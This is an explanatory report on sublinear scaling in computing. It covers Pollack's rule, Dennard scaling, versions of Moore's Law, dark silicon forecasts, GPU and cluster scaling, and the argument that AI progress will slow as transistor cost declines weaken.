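# Sublinear Scaling of Computing Performance and AI Progress as Moore's Law Weakens

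## What sublinear scaling and Moore's Law are

Computing performance scales sublinearly when doubling an input, such as the transistors on a chip or the chips in a data center, less than doubles performance. For decades this mattered little because of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, historically with a falling cost per transistor. A buyer who got a poor return on extra transistors could wait two years and buy twice as many for a similar price. That trend is now weakening while artificial intelligence (AI) developers depend on ever more computing, and experts disagree about whether AI progress will slow as a result.

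A power law expresses the relation:

performance = constant × input^a

The number a is the scaling exponent. Doubling the input multiplies performance by 2^a, so scaling is linear when a is 1 and sublinear when a is below 1. With a = 0.5, twice the input gives 1.41 times the performance, and doubling the performance takes four times the input. Some sublinear scaling comes from geometry. A chip's capacity grows with its area, but its connections to the outside may have to fit along its edge (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). A square chip with four times the area has only twice the edge length, so the room for connections scales with area with an exponent of 0.5.

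Under a power law with an exponent a below 1, output has no upper limit. Each doubling of the input brings the same percentage gain as the last but requires twice as much additional input. Real systems follow such a law only over a limited range, and a measured exponent applies only within that range.

### Three relations that share the name

Discussions of sublinear scaling often conflate how a chip's performance grows with its transistor count, how a cluster's output grows with its number of chips, and how an AI model's ability grows with the computing used to train it. These three relationships have different causes and very different exponents.

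Engineers have long used an exponent of about 0.5 for a single processor core, a rule of thumb known as Pollack's rule. Chips that spread their transistors over many cores can achieve a higher exponent if the work can be split into parts that run in parallel.

In a cluster, the losses come from coordination. In most large training runs, each machine processes its own share of the data, and then all of them combine their results before the next step begins. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest machine needs, and *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) notes that adding machines makes a delay more likely. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from training a 7-billion-parameter language model on Nvidia H100 chips. With the workload per chip held constant, output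 per chip fell by 37% between 128 and 2,048 chips, so 16 times the chips gave about ten times the output, and the exponent *a* was about 0.83. Output scaled less well when a fixed batch of work was split across 16 times as many chips. The share of peak speed that the chips achieved fell from 40% to under 15%, so total output rose less than sixfold and the exponent was below 0.65.

The exponent for AI models is far smaller. Researchers usually track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin cites OpenAI's 2020 finding that ten times as much computing lowers loss by about 11%, an exponent of about 0.05. Later estimates are similar but depend on the fitting method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 0.044 for a simple power law and 0.065 for one that includes a minimum possible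 loss. A fit that allows the slope to change gives about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for large ones, so a single exponent may overstate the returns for large runs.

A loss exponent of 0.05 describes how models learn, not how good the chips are, so it would be the same if hardware scaled perfectly. It is also of little use for measuring usefulness, since nobody has a reliable way to translate 11% lower loss into what a model can do. Multiplying the exponent that relates chips to computing by the one that relates computing to loss shows how adding chips affects loss. In the H100 experiment, sixteen times the chips running for the same time would supply ten times the computing, which would lower loss by 11%.

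### Moore's Law per area, per chip and per dollar

Moore's Law began as a statement about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package across them, but also raises the risk that a defect ruins the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, which was about 50 per chip in 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

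Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger in area, and finer lines had fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, mostly removing wasted space between components. Little waste was left to remove, so Moore predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

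The modern wording, as in Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject, is that transistors per chip double every two years with minimal rise in cost. At least three claims hide in that sentence, and two identities relate them:

transistors per chip = transistors per area × chip area

transistors per dollar = transistors per area ÷ manufacturing cost per area

The number of transistors per chip can therefore stay on schedule while density falls behind, if chips get bigger. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) reports that this happened before the mid-1990s, when density doubled only about every three years and larger chips kept the count per chip on its two-year trend. At those rates, chip area has to double every six years. Density then sped up to a doubling every year and a half before settling at nearly two years. The date given for the slowdown of Moore's Law therefore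 depends on which version is meant, since the law would have appeared to be failing in the 1980s if judged by density alone.

Density can also rise without making transistors cheaper. For decades manufacturers held the cost of a square centimeter of finished silicon roughly flat through fewer defects, larger wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) and faster machines, so nearly all of each gain in density reached buyers as cheaper transistors. Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of circuit patterns), wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that by 2015 the cost per area was rising about 10% a year, while the area per transistor was shrinking about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so a transistor still became about 17% cheaper each year. If the area per transistor shrank by only 10% a year, however, a rise of about 11% a year in cost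 per area would stop transistors getting cheaper, even as density kept rising.

The names of manufacturing generations don't help distinguish these versions. The industry calls each generation a process node and labels it with a length, such as 3 nanometers (nm). The labels once followed the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, but they no longer measure any feature of the chip.

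### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors used to bring a further benefit, which is easy to confuse with Moore's Law because the two ran together for so long. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its operating voltage by the same factor. Under this rule, now known as Dennard scaling, power per unit of area stays constant. A typical generation shrank lengths and voltage by 30%, to 0.7 of their former values, and the consequences follow in order:

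1. Area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space.
2. To switch, a transistor must move a small amount of charge. The time this takes equals capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times voltage, divided by current. All three fall to 0.7, so the time falls to 0.7 and the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.
3. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, or 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. That is a saving of about 65%.
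4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. Each switch takes 0.34 of the energy and there are 1.4 times as many per second, so power per transistor falls by about half.
5. Half the power on half the area leaves power per area where it was.

A new generation thus offered twice the transistors, running 40% faster, for the same electricity and cooling. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, call this "almost too good to be true". It explains why an exponent of 0.5 caused the industry so little trouble. Doubling the transistors made a core about 1.4 times as fast, and the faster clock added another factor of 1.4, so performance nearly doubled.

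Dennard's group had tested the rule by building transistors at one-fifth scale, whose electrical behavior matched that of the larger ones once the graph axes were rescaled. They also found that leakage does not follow the rule. A transistor still leaks a little current below its threshold voltage, the point at which it starts to conduct. How quickly this leakage falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature and does not change when the transistor shrinks, so each cut in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting so much power that engineers could not lower the threshold further, and the supply voltage had to stay up too. The supply voltage had fallen from 5 volts in 1990, but it was still just under 1 volt in 2019.

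When the voltage is fixed in the same calculation, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. If the clock still speeds up by 1.4 times, each transistor uses as much power as before, and with twice as many in the same space, power per area doubles. Rieger puts the peak in power per area at about 100 watts per square centimeter in the mid-2000s, beyond which it is very hard to keep a chip from overheating. Part of this heat came from designers raising clock speeds by about 1.8 times per generation in the late 1990s, well above the 1.4 in the rule. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues also acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry never followed Dennard's recipe completely. After the mid-2000s, the number of transistors kept growing, but clock speeds stopped rising.

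### Chips and units

Because clock speeds had stopped rising, more performance had to come from doing more operations at the same time. An accelerator is a chip specialized for massively parallel arithmetic. The most common kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units and was originally built to draw 3-D images. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is custom-designed for machine learning. Accelerators are very well suited to the large matrix multiplications in AI models.

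The basic unit of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits that store each number. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data than arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so the same chip can do more of it per second, but with more rounding error.

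The advertised figure is also a peak. Utilization is the share of it that a real workload achieves, and it enters directly into training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at 40% utilization, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

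Two ratios measure how efficiently a system computes. Price-performance is performance per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation, and excludes electricity. Performance per watt accounts for electricity use. Since a watt is one joule per second, operations per second per watt is the same as operations per joule. One ratio can change without the other, and either can get worse as a system grows. In the H100 experiment, chips drew almost as much power in the large cluster as in the small one (620 watts each, compared with 658), but those in the large cluster spent much of their time waiting for data, so performance per watt was a third lower.

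### What the exponent does to growth

Performance grows exponentially as long as the input does, even when the exponent a is low. The exponent multiplies the logarithmic growth rate, so if the input doubles every T years, performance doubles every T/a years. The formula therefore doesn't support the common view that a low exponent means progress must stop.

With a = 0.5 and transistors doubling every two years, performance doubles every four years, growing about 19% a year. If transistors take three years to double, performance takes six, growing about 12% a year. The table also shows the linear case and the exponent from the H100 cluster, applied here to a general input.

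| Exponent a | Yearly growth, input doubling every 2 years | Yearly growth, input doubling every 3 years | Total gain over 20 years, 2-year and 3-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 26% | 1,024× and 102× |
| 0.83 | 33% | 21% | about 315× and 46× |
| 0.5 | 19% | 12% | 32× and 10× |

Moving down a column shows the loss from sublinear scaling, which is large but steady and was present throughout the decades when computers improved fastest. Moving from the two-year column to the three-year column shows a real slowdown, which lengthens doubling times by half in every row, for linear and sublinear systems alike.

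The exponent does affect cost. At a = 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the transistors. If the price of a transistor halves every two years, a buyer with a fixed budget can double performance in four years. If the price stays flat, doubling performance quadruples the cost, and doubling it again raises the cost to sixteen times the original. Falling prices used to offset this increase. For AI, the important questions are what happens when transistor counts grow more slowly, and how far better chip design, simpler arithmetic or more spending can compensate.

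## Why twice the transistors did not make processors twice as fast

The general-purpose processor, the chip that runs a computer's operating system and everyday software, is the best-documented case of sublinear scaling. Until the mid-2000s, most of these chips had a single core, the unit that carries out instructions, and designers used each generation's new transistors to make that core more elaborate. The extra transistors added little speed from the start, but transistors were also getting faster, which hid the problem until higher clock speeds began to produce more heat than a chip could shed.

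### Pollack's rule

In *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* (1999), Fred Pollack, who directed microprocessor research at Intel, examined how efficiently the company had used its transistors. To separate better design from better manufacturing, Pollack compared each new design with its predecessor built in the same process, with transistors of the same size. The 486 took up 3.1 times the area of the 386, the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times the area of the Pentium. The new designs ran integer programs (those that work mainly with whole numbers, as most everyday software does) only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, so performance grew roughly with the square root of area.

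Those gains are close to 1.41 and 1.73, the square roots of 2 and 3. Pollack's rule is the generalization that a single core's performance grows as the square root of its area or transistor count.

Three pairs of chips from one company are weak evidence for a rule, but a much larger data set also supports it. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and estimates how each would perform if built in the same process. Performance grew as core area to the power 0.46, which is almost a square root, and as transistor count to the power 0.37. At 0.37, doubling performance takes about 6.5 times the transistors, compared with four times under a square-root rule.

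A program is a list of instructions meant to run one after another, and a core speeds it up by working on several at once without changing the result. The core splits each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line (a pipeline), and handles several instructions in each stage. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, explains why the hardware needed for this grows faster than the speed gained. Any arithmetic unit may need a result that another has just produced, so designers wire the units directly to one another, and the number of wires grows with the square of the number of units. Similarly, to start twice as many instructions at once, the circuits that choose them need twice as many outputs, and each output must search a longer stretch of the program for instructions that don't depend on unfinished ones. Most programs contain few such instructions. Designers stopped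 at about four instructions at a time, and practically all processors in 2018 handled between two and eight.

When an instruction has to wait for data, a core that can reorder instructions runs later ones in the meantime. To look further ahead, it has to predict the outcomes of more branches, which are points where the program can continue in either of two ways. About one instruction in ten is a branch. If the core predicts each branch correctly 95% of the time and has 80 instructions in progress, eight of them branches, all eight predictions are right 66% of the time. With 160 instructions in progress, all sixteen predictions are right only 44% of the time, so more of the added hardware works on instructions that the core will discard.

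Enlarging the caches, the small fast memories on the chip, also brings diminishing returns. When a core doesn't find its data in the cache, it must wait for main memory, which has become faster by only about 7% a year, far more slowly than processors. Danowitz and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the share of cache lookups that miss falls with the square root of the cache's size, so halving the misses takes a cache four times as large.

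Some additions used transistors and energy more efficiently than others. In the Intel designs that *The Future of Microprocessors* compares, the first on-chip caches and simple pipelines raised performance without hurting energy efficiency. Handling several instructions per stage and reordering them also raised performance sizably, but reduced energy efficiency. Very deep pipelines gave the least performance for the area and power they used. Designers kept deepening pipelines anyway because shorter stages allow a faster clock.

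### The power limit

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Under Dennard scaling, each generation halved both this power and the area of a given design, so power density stayed constant.

Pollack's figures for the 1990s show how far Intel had departed from this recipe. Clock frequency doubled each generation, while voltage fell only to 0.8 of its previous value. Capacitance fell to 0.7. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it changed by a factor of 0.7 × 0.64 × 2, or about 0.9. Because the area halved, power density rose by about 80%, the top of the 30 to 80% range Pollack gave for each generation. Intel's chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate.

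Voltage matters most because it is squared in the formula, but it never fell as fast as Dennard's scaling rules required. Manufacturers kept it at 5 volts until the early 1990s because the other chips in a computer used 5 volts. According to Danowitz and colleagues, it then fell only with the square root of feature size until the 130 nm generation, and more slowly after that because leakage through switched-off transistors limited further cuts.

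Much of the rise in clock speeds had come from longer pipelines rather than faster transistors. The 386 had a two-stage pipeline, and the last Pentium 4 design had more than 30 stages. If clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz instead of several GHz. But long pipelines waste energy, because they need more circuits to hold intermediate results and discard more work after a wrong guess about which instructions come next. González cites studies that put the best pipeline length at around 50 stages for speed alone, but far lower when power use is also considered. The industry went back to between 10 and 20 stages. Transistors continued to get somewhat faster, but clock speeds stayed flat because designers used the gain to do more work in each stage.

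Processor power density rose more than 32-fold from the 386 to the chips of 2005. It would have risen much further without techniques such as cutting off the clock signal to idle circuits. By 2005 these techniques had reduced power about eightfold, but the savings stopped growing at about that time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the main limit on the speed of single processors.

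The power limit changed how designers could use transistors. *The Future of Microprocessors* gives the example of a 100-square-millimeter desktop chip made in the 45 nm process. Filled with cache, it would hold 16 megabytes and draw less than 10 watts. Filled with logic, the circuits that do the computing, it would hold 75 million transistors and draw almost 90 watts. A desktop limit of 65 watts leaves room for 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache, which is what Intel's Core 2 Duo had. More logic would have fit on the chip, but it would have exceeded the power limit.

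### How fast single cores improved

According to a textbook chapter by Hennessy, computer performance grew about 25% a year in the first 25 years of electronic computing, and about 35% a year after the microprocessor arrived in the late 1970s. In the figures González cites, performance on SPEC, a standard suite of test programs, grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22% a year after that.

Other measurements give lower rates. The Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate trend to the results of each version of SPEC's integer test. In *KHARMA* (2024), a chapter on software for simulating black holes, Prather uses the PassMark benchmark and finds that single-core performance has grown about 9% a year since 2008.

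| Source and measure | Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| González, SPEC | 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
| González, SPEC | after 2003 | 22% | 3.5 |
| The Shape of Code, SPECint | 1992 version | 26.2% | 3.0 |
| The Shape of Code, SPECint | 1995 version | 25.9% | 3.0 |
| The Shape of Code, SPECint | 2000 version | 14.2% | 5.2 |
| The Shape of Code, SPECint | 2007 version | 13.9% | 5.3 |
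| The Shape of Code, SPECint | 2017 version | 10.5% | 6.9 |
| Prather, PassMark | since 2008 | 9% | 8.3 |

The two SPEC series differ by a factor of two for the 1990s, probably because the 52% figure is based on each year's leading machines, while The Shape of Code fits its trends to machines of all kinds. Both show growth falling by about half in the early 2000s. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes an even lower estimate from Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted 19% a year but believed the real figure was nearer 5%.

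SPEC scores probably overstate how much hardware contributed in the later period. Danowitz and colleagues found that scores on one SPEC test program, which simulates a quantum computer, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, got better at optimizing it. Many manufacturers also ran the tests with a setting that spreads work over several cores, so some "single-core" gains came from extra cores.

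### Many cores and Amdahl's law

In 2004 Intel cancelled its next single-core design and began putting several cores on each chip. Pollack had listed this option five years earlier, noting that performance would then grow roughly in proportion to chip area instead of to the square root of the area.

By Pollack's rule, a core with four units of logic runs twice as fast as a core with one unit. The same logic could make four small cores with a combined speed of four. If the work divides evenly among them, the small cores finish it in half the time the large core needs. *The Future of Microprocessors* applies the rule to 150 million logic transistors, measuring speed relative to a standard core of 25 million. One huge core would have a speed of about 2.5, and six standard cores would have a combined speed of 6. Thirty small cores would reach 13, though each alone would have less than half the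 speed of a standard core.

The catch is that the work has to divide. Hennessy (2020), looking back on the multicore era, points out that it made programmers responsible for finding the parallelism, a job that the hardware had previously done for them. Gene Amdahl had described the limit in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on n cores and the rest must run on one, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

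If a job takes 100 seconds on one core and 95 seconds of that work can run in parallel, 16 cores finish the parallel part in 5.9 seconds. The serial part still takes 5 seconds, so the whole job takes 10.9 seconds and runs 9.1 times as fast. With 1,024 cores, the parallel part takes only 0.09 seconds and the speedup is 19.6. Using 64 times as many cores makes the job little more than twice as fast, and 1,023 of them are idle 98% of the time. Because the serial part always takes 5 seconds, no number of cores can make the job more than 20 times as fast as it is on one.

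Amdahl's law is a stricter limit than Pollack's rule because it caps the speedup from adding cores, whereas a square root keeps growing. It also implies that the four small cores are faster than the large one only if more than two-thirds of the work is parallel. Relative to the time one small core would need, the four take (1 − p) + p/4 and the large core takes 1/2. Much desktop software in 2005 was less parallel than that, which is why chips kept a few large cores instead of switching to dozens of small ones.

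Amdahl's law, however, assumes that the size of the job is fixed. If the job grows to 9,500 seconds of parallel work but still has only 5 seconds of serial work, it runs about 670 times as fast on 1,024 cores as on one. Extra cores are therefore much more useful for solving bigger problems than for solving the same problem faster.

### The dark silicon forecast

After Dennard scaling ended, doubling the number of cores at the same clock speed also increased power use. If the power budget is fixed, part of the chip must stay off, and engineers call that part dark silicon. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how large it would become and how much performance more cores could still add.

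Their forecast combined three models. The first projected how the area, speed and power of transistors would change over five generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm. Its optimistic version used the industry's official roadmap, with clock speeds rising 31% per generation, while its conservative version had them rising 6%. The second model described the best available cores, based on 20 Intel and AMD processors built at 45 nm. On its fitted curve, doubling a core's benchmark score from 20 to 40 raises its power use from about 10 watts to 30. The third model estimated how fast a whole chip would run 12 real parallel programs, in which 75% to 99.99% of the work could run in parallel. It accounted for Amdahl's law, caches and memory bandwidth.

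The group then searched for the best chip in each generation, adding cores until it ran out of area or power, or until more cores stopped helping. It started with a 2008 four-core Intel chip whose cores occupied 111 square millimeters and drew 125 watts. The forecast held both figures fixed.

Doubling performance every generation would have multiplied it by 32 over five generations. The optimistic projection was a 7.9-fold increase by 2024, or 16% a year. The conservative projection, which the researchers thought closer to recent history, was a 3.7-fold increase by 2018, or 14% a year. Even under the optimistic assumptions, 21% of the core area would be dark (powered off) at 22 nm, and more than half at 8 nm. The paper's often-quoted "24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9, whereas the ratio between them is about four.

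Many programs also had too little parallel work to run much faster on more cores. Even with practically unlimited power, eight of the 12 programs ran no more than ten times as fast. In the journal version of the study, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, the best chip at 8 nm has 442 cores, but 35 cores give 90% of its speedup.

The forecast drew objections at once. In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) rejected the premise that future chips would have to keep cores switched off. Chips could instead run every core more slowly. A slower clock permits a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage, so power falls faster than performance. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Esmaeilzadeh acknowledged that some people found the conclusions too pessimistic, but said that early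 measurements were worse than forecast.

The conservative forecast was about right on clock speed. It predicted a 34% rise over ten years, which would take the baseline chip from 3.2 to 4.3 GHz. Leading processors listed in *cpu performance end 2025* peak between 3.7 and 5.0 GHz. The industry roadmap was far too high, implying 11.8 GHz for one ordinary 2008 design by the 8 nm generation.

The forecast did worse on cores. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned that the multicore era might end in 2014, after nine years, yet AMD's largest server processor of late 2024 has 192 cores and Intel's has 128. Throughput also grew faster than they expected. In Prather's data, whole-processor performance on parallel work rose about 32% a year, or 16-fold in a decade, compared with 3.7-fold in the conservative forecast. The comparison is imperfect because PassMark divides among cores more easily than many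 of the 12 programs did, and manufacturers did not hold power fixed. The two server chips draw up to 500 watts, nearly four times as much as the entire 2008 chip. The forecast was for 125 watts, so these chips don't disprove it, but the researchers did underestimate how much power buyers would accept.

The power limit was real, but it has mostly made cores slower instead of forcing some to be switched off. González describes processors that cannot run at full voltage when all cores are busy. AMD's 192-core chip can reach 3.7 GHz, but its guaranteed speed is 2.25 GHz.

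### Why GPUs lost less

The same model predicted that chips built like GPUs would improve only 2.7-fold on the 12 test programs by 2024, even under the optimistic assumptions, because memory bandwidth and a shortage of parallel work would hold them back. But the losses depended mostly on the workload. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modeled ray tracing, a graphics task, the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

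Under Pollack's rule, doubling the complexity of one core does not double its speed. GPUs avoid this by leaving out most of the machinery that causes it, which predicts branches and reorders instructions. Designers use the space for more arithmetic units, and doubling the number of units doubles the peak rate of arithmetic. Groups of units also carry out the same instruction on different data, so they share the circuits that fetch and decode it. Pollack reported in 1999 that adding instructions of this kind to ordinary processors increased area and power by less than 10% and made graphics and video routines 1.5 to 4 times as fast.

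Waiting for memory also slows GPUs less. An ordinary core uses large caches and guesswork to avoid waiting, whereas a GPU keeps thousands of independent tasks ready and switches to another whenever one has to wait. This works only when there are enough independent tasks. Graphics provides them because most of the calculations for one pixel don't depend on those for the next. The multiplications and additions in a neural network are independent to a similar degree, so Amdahl's law sets a very high limit on how much parallel processing can speed them up.

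Prather compares the growth of GPUs with that of ordinary processors over roughly the same years:

| Measure | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Single processor core (PassMark) | 9% | 2.3× |
| Whole processor, parallel work (PassMark) | 32% | 16× |
| GPU, peak FLOP/s | 40% | 30× |
| For comparison: transistors doubling every two years | 41% | 32× |

The GPU rate almost exactly matches Moore's Law, which would put the exponent relating peak performance to transistor count close to 1. The single-core rate can't be used to test Pollack's rule, because after 2005 designers used most of the new transistors for caches and extra cores.

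The comparison is biased toward GPUs in two ways. The GPU figures are peak arithmetic rates from manufacturers and reviewers, while the processor figures are scores on actual tests. GPUs rarely reach their peak rates. They have also drawn more power over time, which accounts for part of their growth. On the other hand, Prather counted only high-precision arithmetic and left out the specialized AI circuits, which improved faster. Neither bias toward GPUs is likely to explain the gap between 2.3-fold and 30-fold.

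A GPU would still run a mostly serial program more slowly than an ordinary processor. Specialized chips can be much faster on work that suits them, and *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* describes one for assembling DNA sequences that is up to 15,000 times as fast as a general-purpose processor. But once specialization makes the arithmetic take almost no time, memory limits the speed of such chips, and programmers have to rework the software to move less data.

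## The case that AI progress will slow

GPUs escaped most of the losses that held back ordinary processors, but a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to what it costs to improve AI. Several researchers argue that each advance in AI takes far more computing than the last, so progress depends on computing getting cheaper quickly, and that this is no longer happening. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University told investors in 2025 that Moore's Law is "basically over", according to *AI investors face post-Moore’s Law reality*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared it dead in 2022 while defending a rise in chip prices.

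*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that AI progress will slow. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, works on making neural networks run with less computing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could do everything people can, which for Dettmers includes physical work.

### Dettmers's argument

The essay also covers robots, business strategy and the biology of the brain. Its argument about computing has six steps:

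1. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computing, because "linear progress needs exponential resources".
2. GPUs used to improve exponentially as well, which cancelled out the growing requirement. Developers paid "roughly linear costs to get linear payoff".
3. GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018".
4. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, and few are left.
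5. Better data centers and better algorithms cannot make up the difference for long.
6. Each further step in AI therefore costs exponentially more, until it becomes physically infeasible.

Dettmers accepts that bigger models are better but objects to the cost of scaling them further. Dettmers calls the current construction of data centers reasonable, partly because more people are using the models, but estimated in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Improvements to racks, the cabinets in which many chips work together, would also run out in 2026 or 2027.

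Dettmers argues that steady progress needs exponential resources, partly for physical reasons. Resources take up space, so the more of them a system gathers in one place, the more they interfere with one another. A large cache, for example, is slower than a small one made with the same technology because the data has farther to travel. Dettmers also thinks that ideas have diminishing returns. Two unrelated ideas can multiply each other's effect, but most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and add little. For example, the alternatives to attention, the part of a language model that gathers information from distant words, look very different but address the same problem, so Dettmers expects small gains from all of them.

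### Features that work only once

In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, Dettmers (2023) uses a simplified example that shows why improving a hardware feature can stop adding much speed. Multiplying two 32-by-32 matrices on a GPU without special circuits takes 504 clock cycles: 200 to fetch the numbers from the GPU's main memory, 272 to read them from a small fast memory near the arithmetic units, and 32 to do the arithmetic. Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single cycle, cut the reading to 34 cycles and the arithmetic to one, so the whole job takes 235 cycles, about half as long. Doubling the speed of the Tensor Cores would then save only half a cycle, because the other 234 cycles are spent fetching and reading the numbers.

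Nvidia's H100 has a further unit that fetches the next block of numbers while the chip works on the current one. This saves another 35 cycles, or 15%, but designers can make this gain only once. The essay also lists high-bandwidth memory and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision as one-off features. Dettmers, who has compared low-precision formats experimentally, argues that manufacturers have already adopted the best ones, and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

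The dates fit the argument poorly. Nvidia's data-center GPUs had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, so half the list came before the supposed peak. If one-off features drove progress both before and after 2018, relying on them does not by itself imply a slowdown. The argument holds only if no more are coming. Moore reasoned similarly in 1975, when chips had little wasted space left to remove, but he predicted a slower pace rather than a halt.

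The essay gives no price figures for a peak in 2018, so that step depends entirely on what records of GPU prices show.

### How much computing steady progress takes

The need for exponentially more computing has better support. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered records of performance and computing power in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape) and oil exploration. They fitted performance against the logarithm of computing power. If that relationship is a straight line, every tenfold increase in computing brings the same gain in performance.

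| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation in performance that computing explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

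In the Elo rating system, a larger gap between two players' ratings means a higher chance that the better player wins. The oil figure holds only after correcting for drilling getting harder as companies use up the easy sites. It also comes from a single company, because the researchers dropped ExxonMobil and Total for having too few data points and Chevron for implausible data.

Chess shows where such a relation can come from. If each player has ten possible moves, each additional move a program looks ahead multiplies the positions it must consider by ten, from 10,000 at four moves to a million at six. In weather forecasting, doubling a model's resolution takes eight times the computing, and running the model many times with slightly different starting conditions can multiply that by another 50 to 100. The US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between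 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

The exact shape of the relation between computing and performance is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which describe most of the fields about as well, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These are close to the exponent of about 0.05 that relates a language model's loss to its training compute. Power laws lead to a similar practical conclusion, because at an exponent of 0.05, doubling performance takes about a million times as much computing.

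The choice of measure matters more. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ten times the computing adds a fixed 242 points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies its odds of winning by about four. Measured by those odds, chess programs improve as computing to the power 0.6, which is better than the square root in Pollack's rule. Whether progress is linear therefore depends on the units, and nobody has agreed on the units for AI.

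The five fields do not include language models, but *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern for them on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For the largest models, using ten times as much computing raises the score by only one or two percentage points. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the fitted curve levels off near 95% and models close to the top of a test have little left to gain. The same increase in computing could produce much larger gains on a harder test.

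### How much credit computing deserves

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in the five fields. These percentages measure how closely performance and computing rose together. Algorithms also improved over the same years, and this kind of statistical fit attributes to computing any improvement that kept pace with it. In chess, the method attributes 12% of the improvement to everything except computing. Yet the same paper cites a test indicating that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing.

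The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether performance jumped when computing power did. In this test, computing power explained only 3% of the variation in chess and 24% in Go. In weather forecasting, the effect was statistically significant only for three-day forecasts. They point out that programmers need time to make use of a new machine, so the test may miss real effects.

Their evidence for cause and effect comes mainly from engineering practice. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for instance, its staff can let a forecast run for twice as long and check whether it improves. Such experiments are strong evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of the improvement in computer chess.

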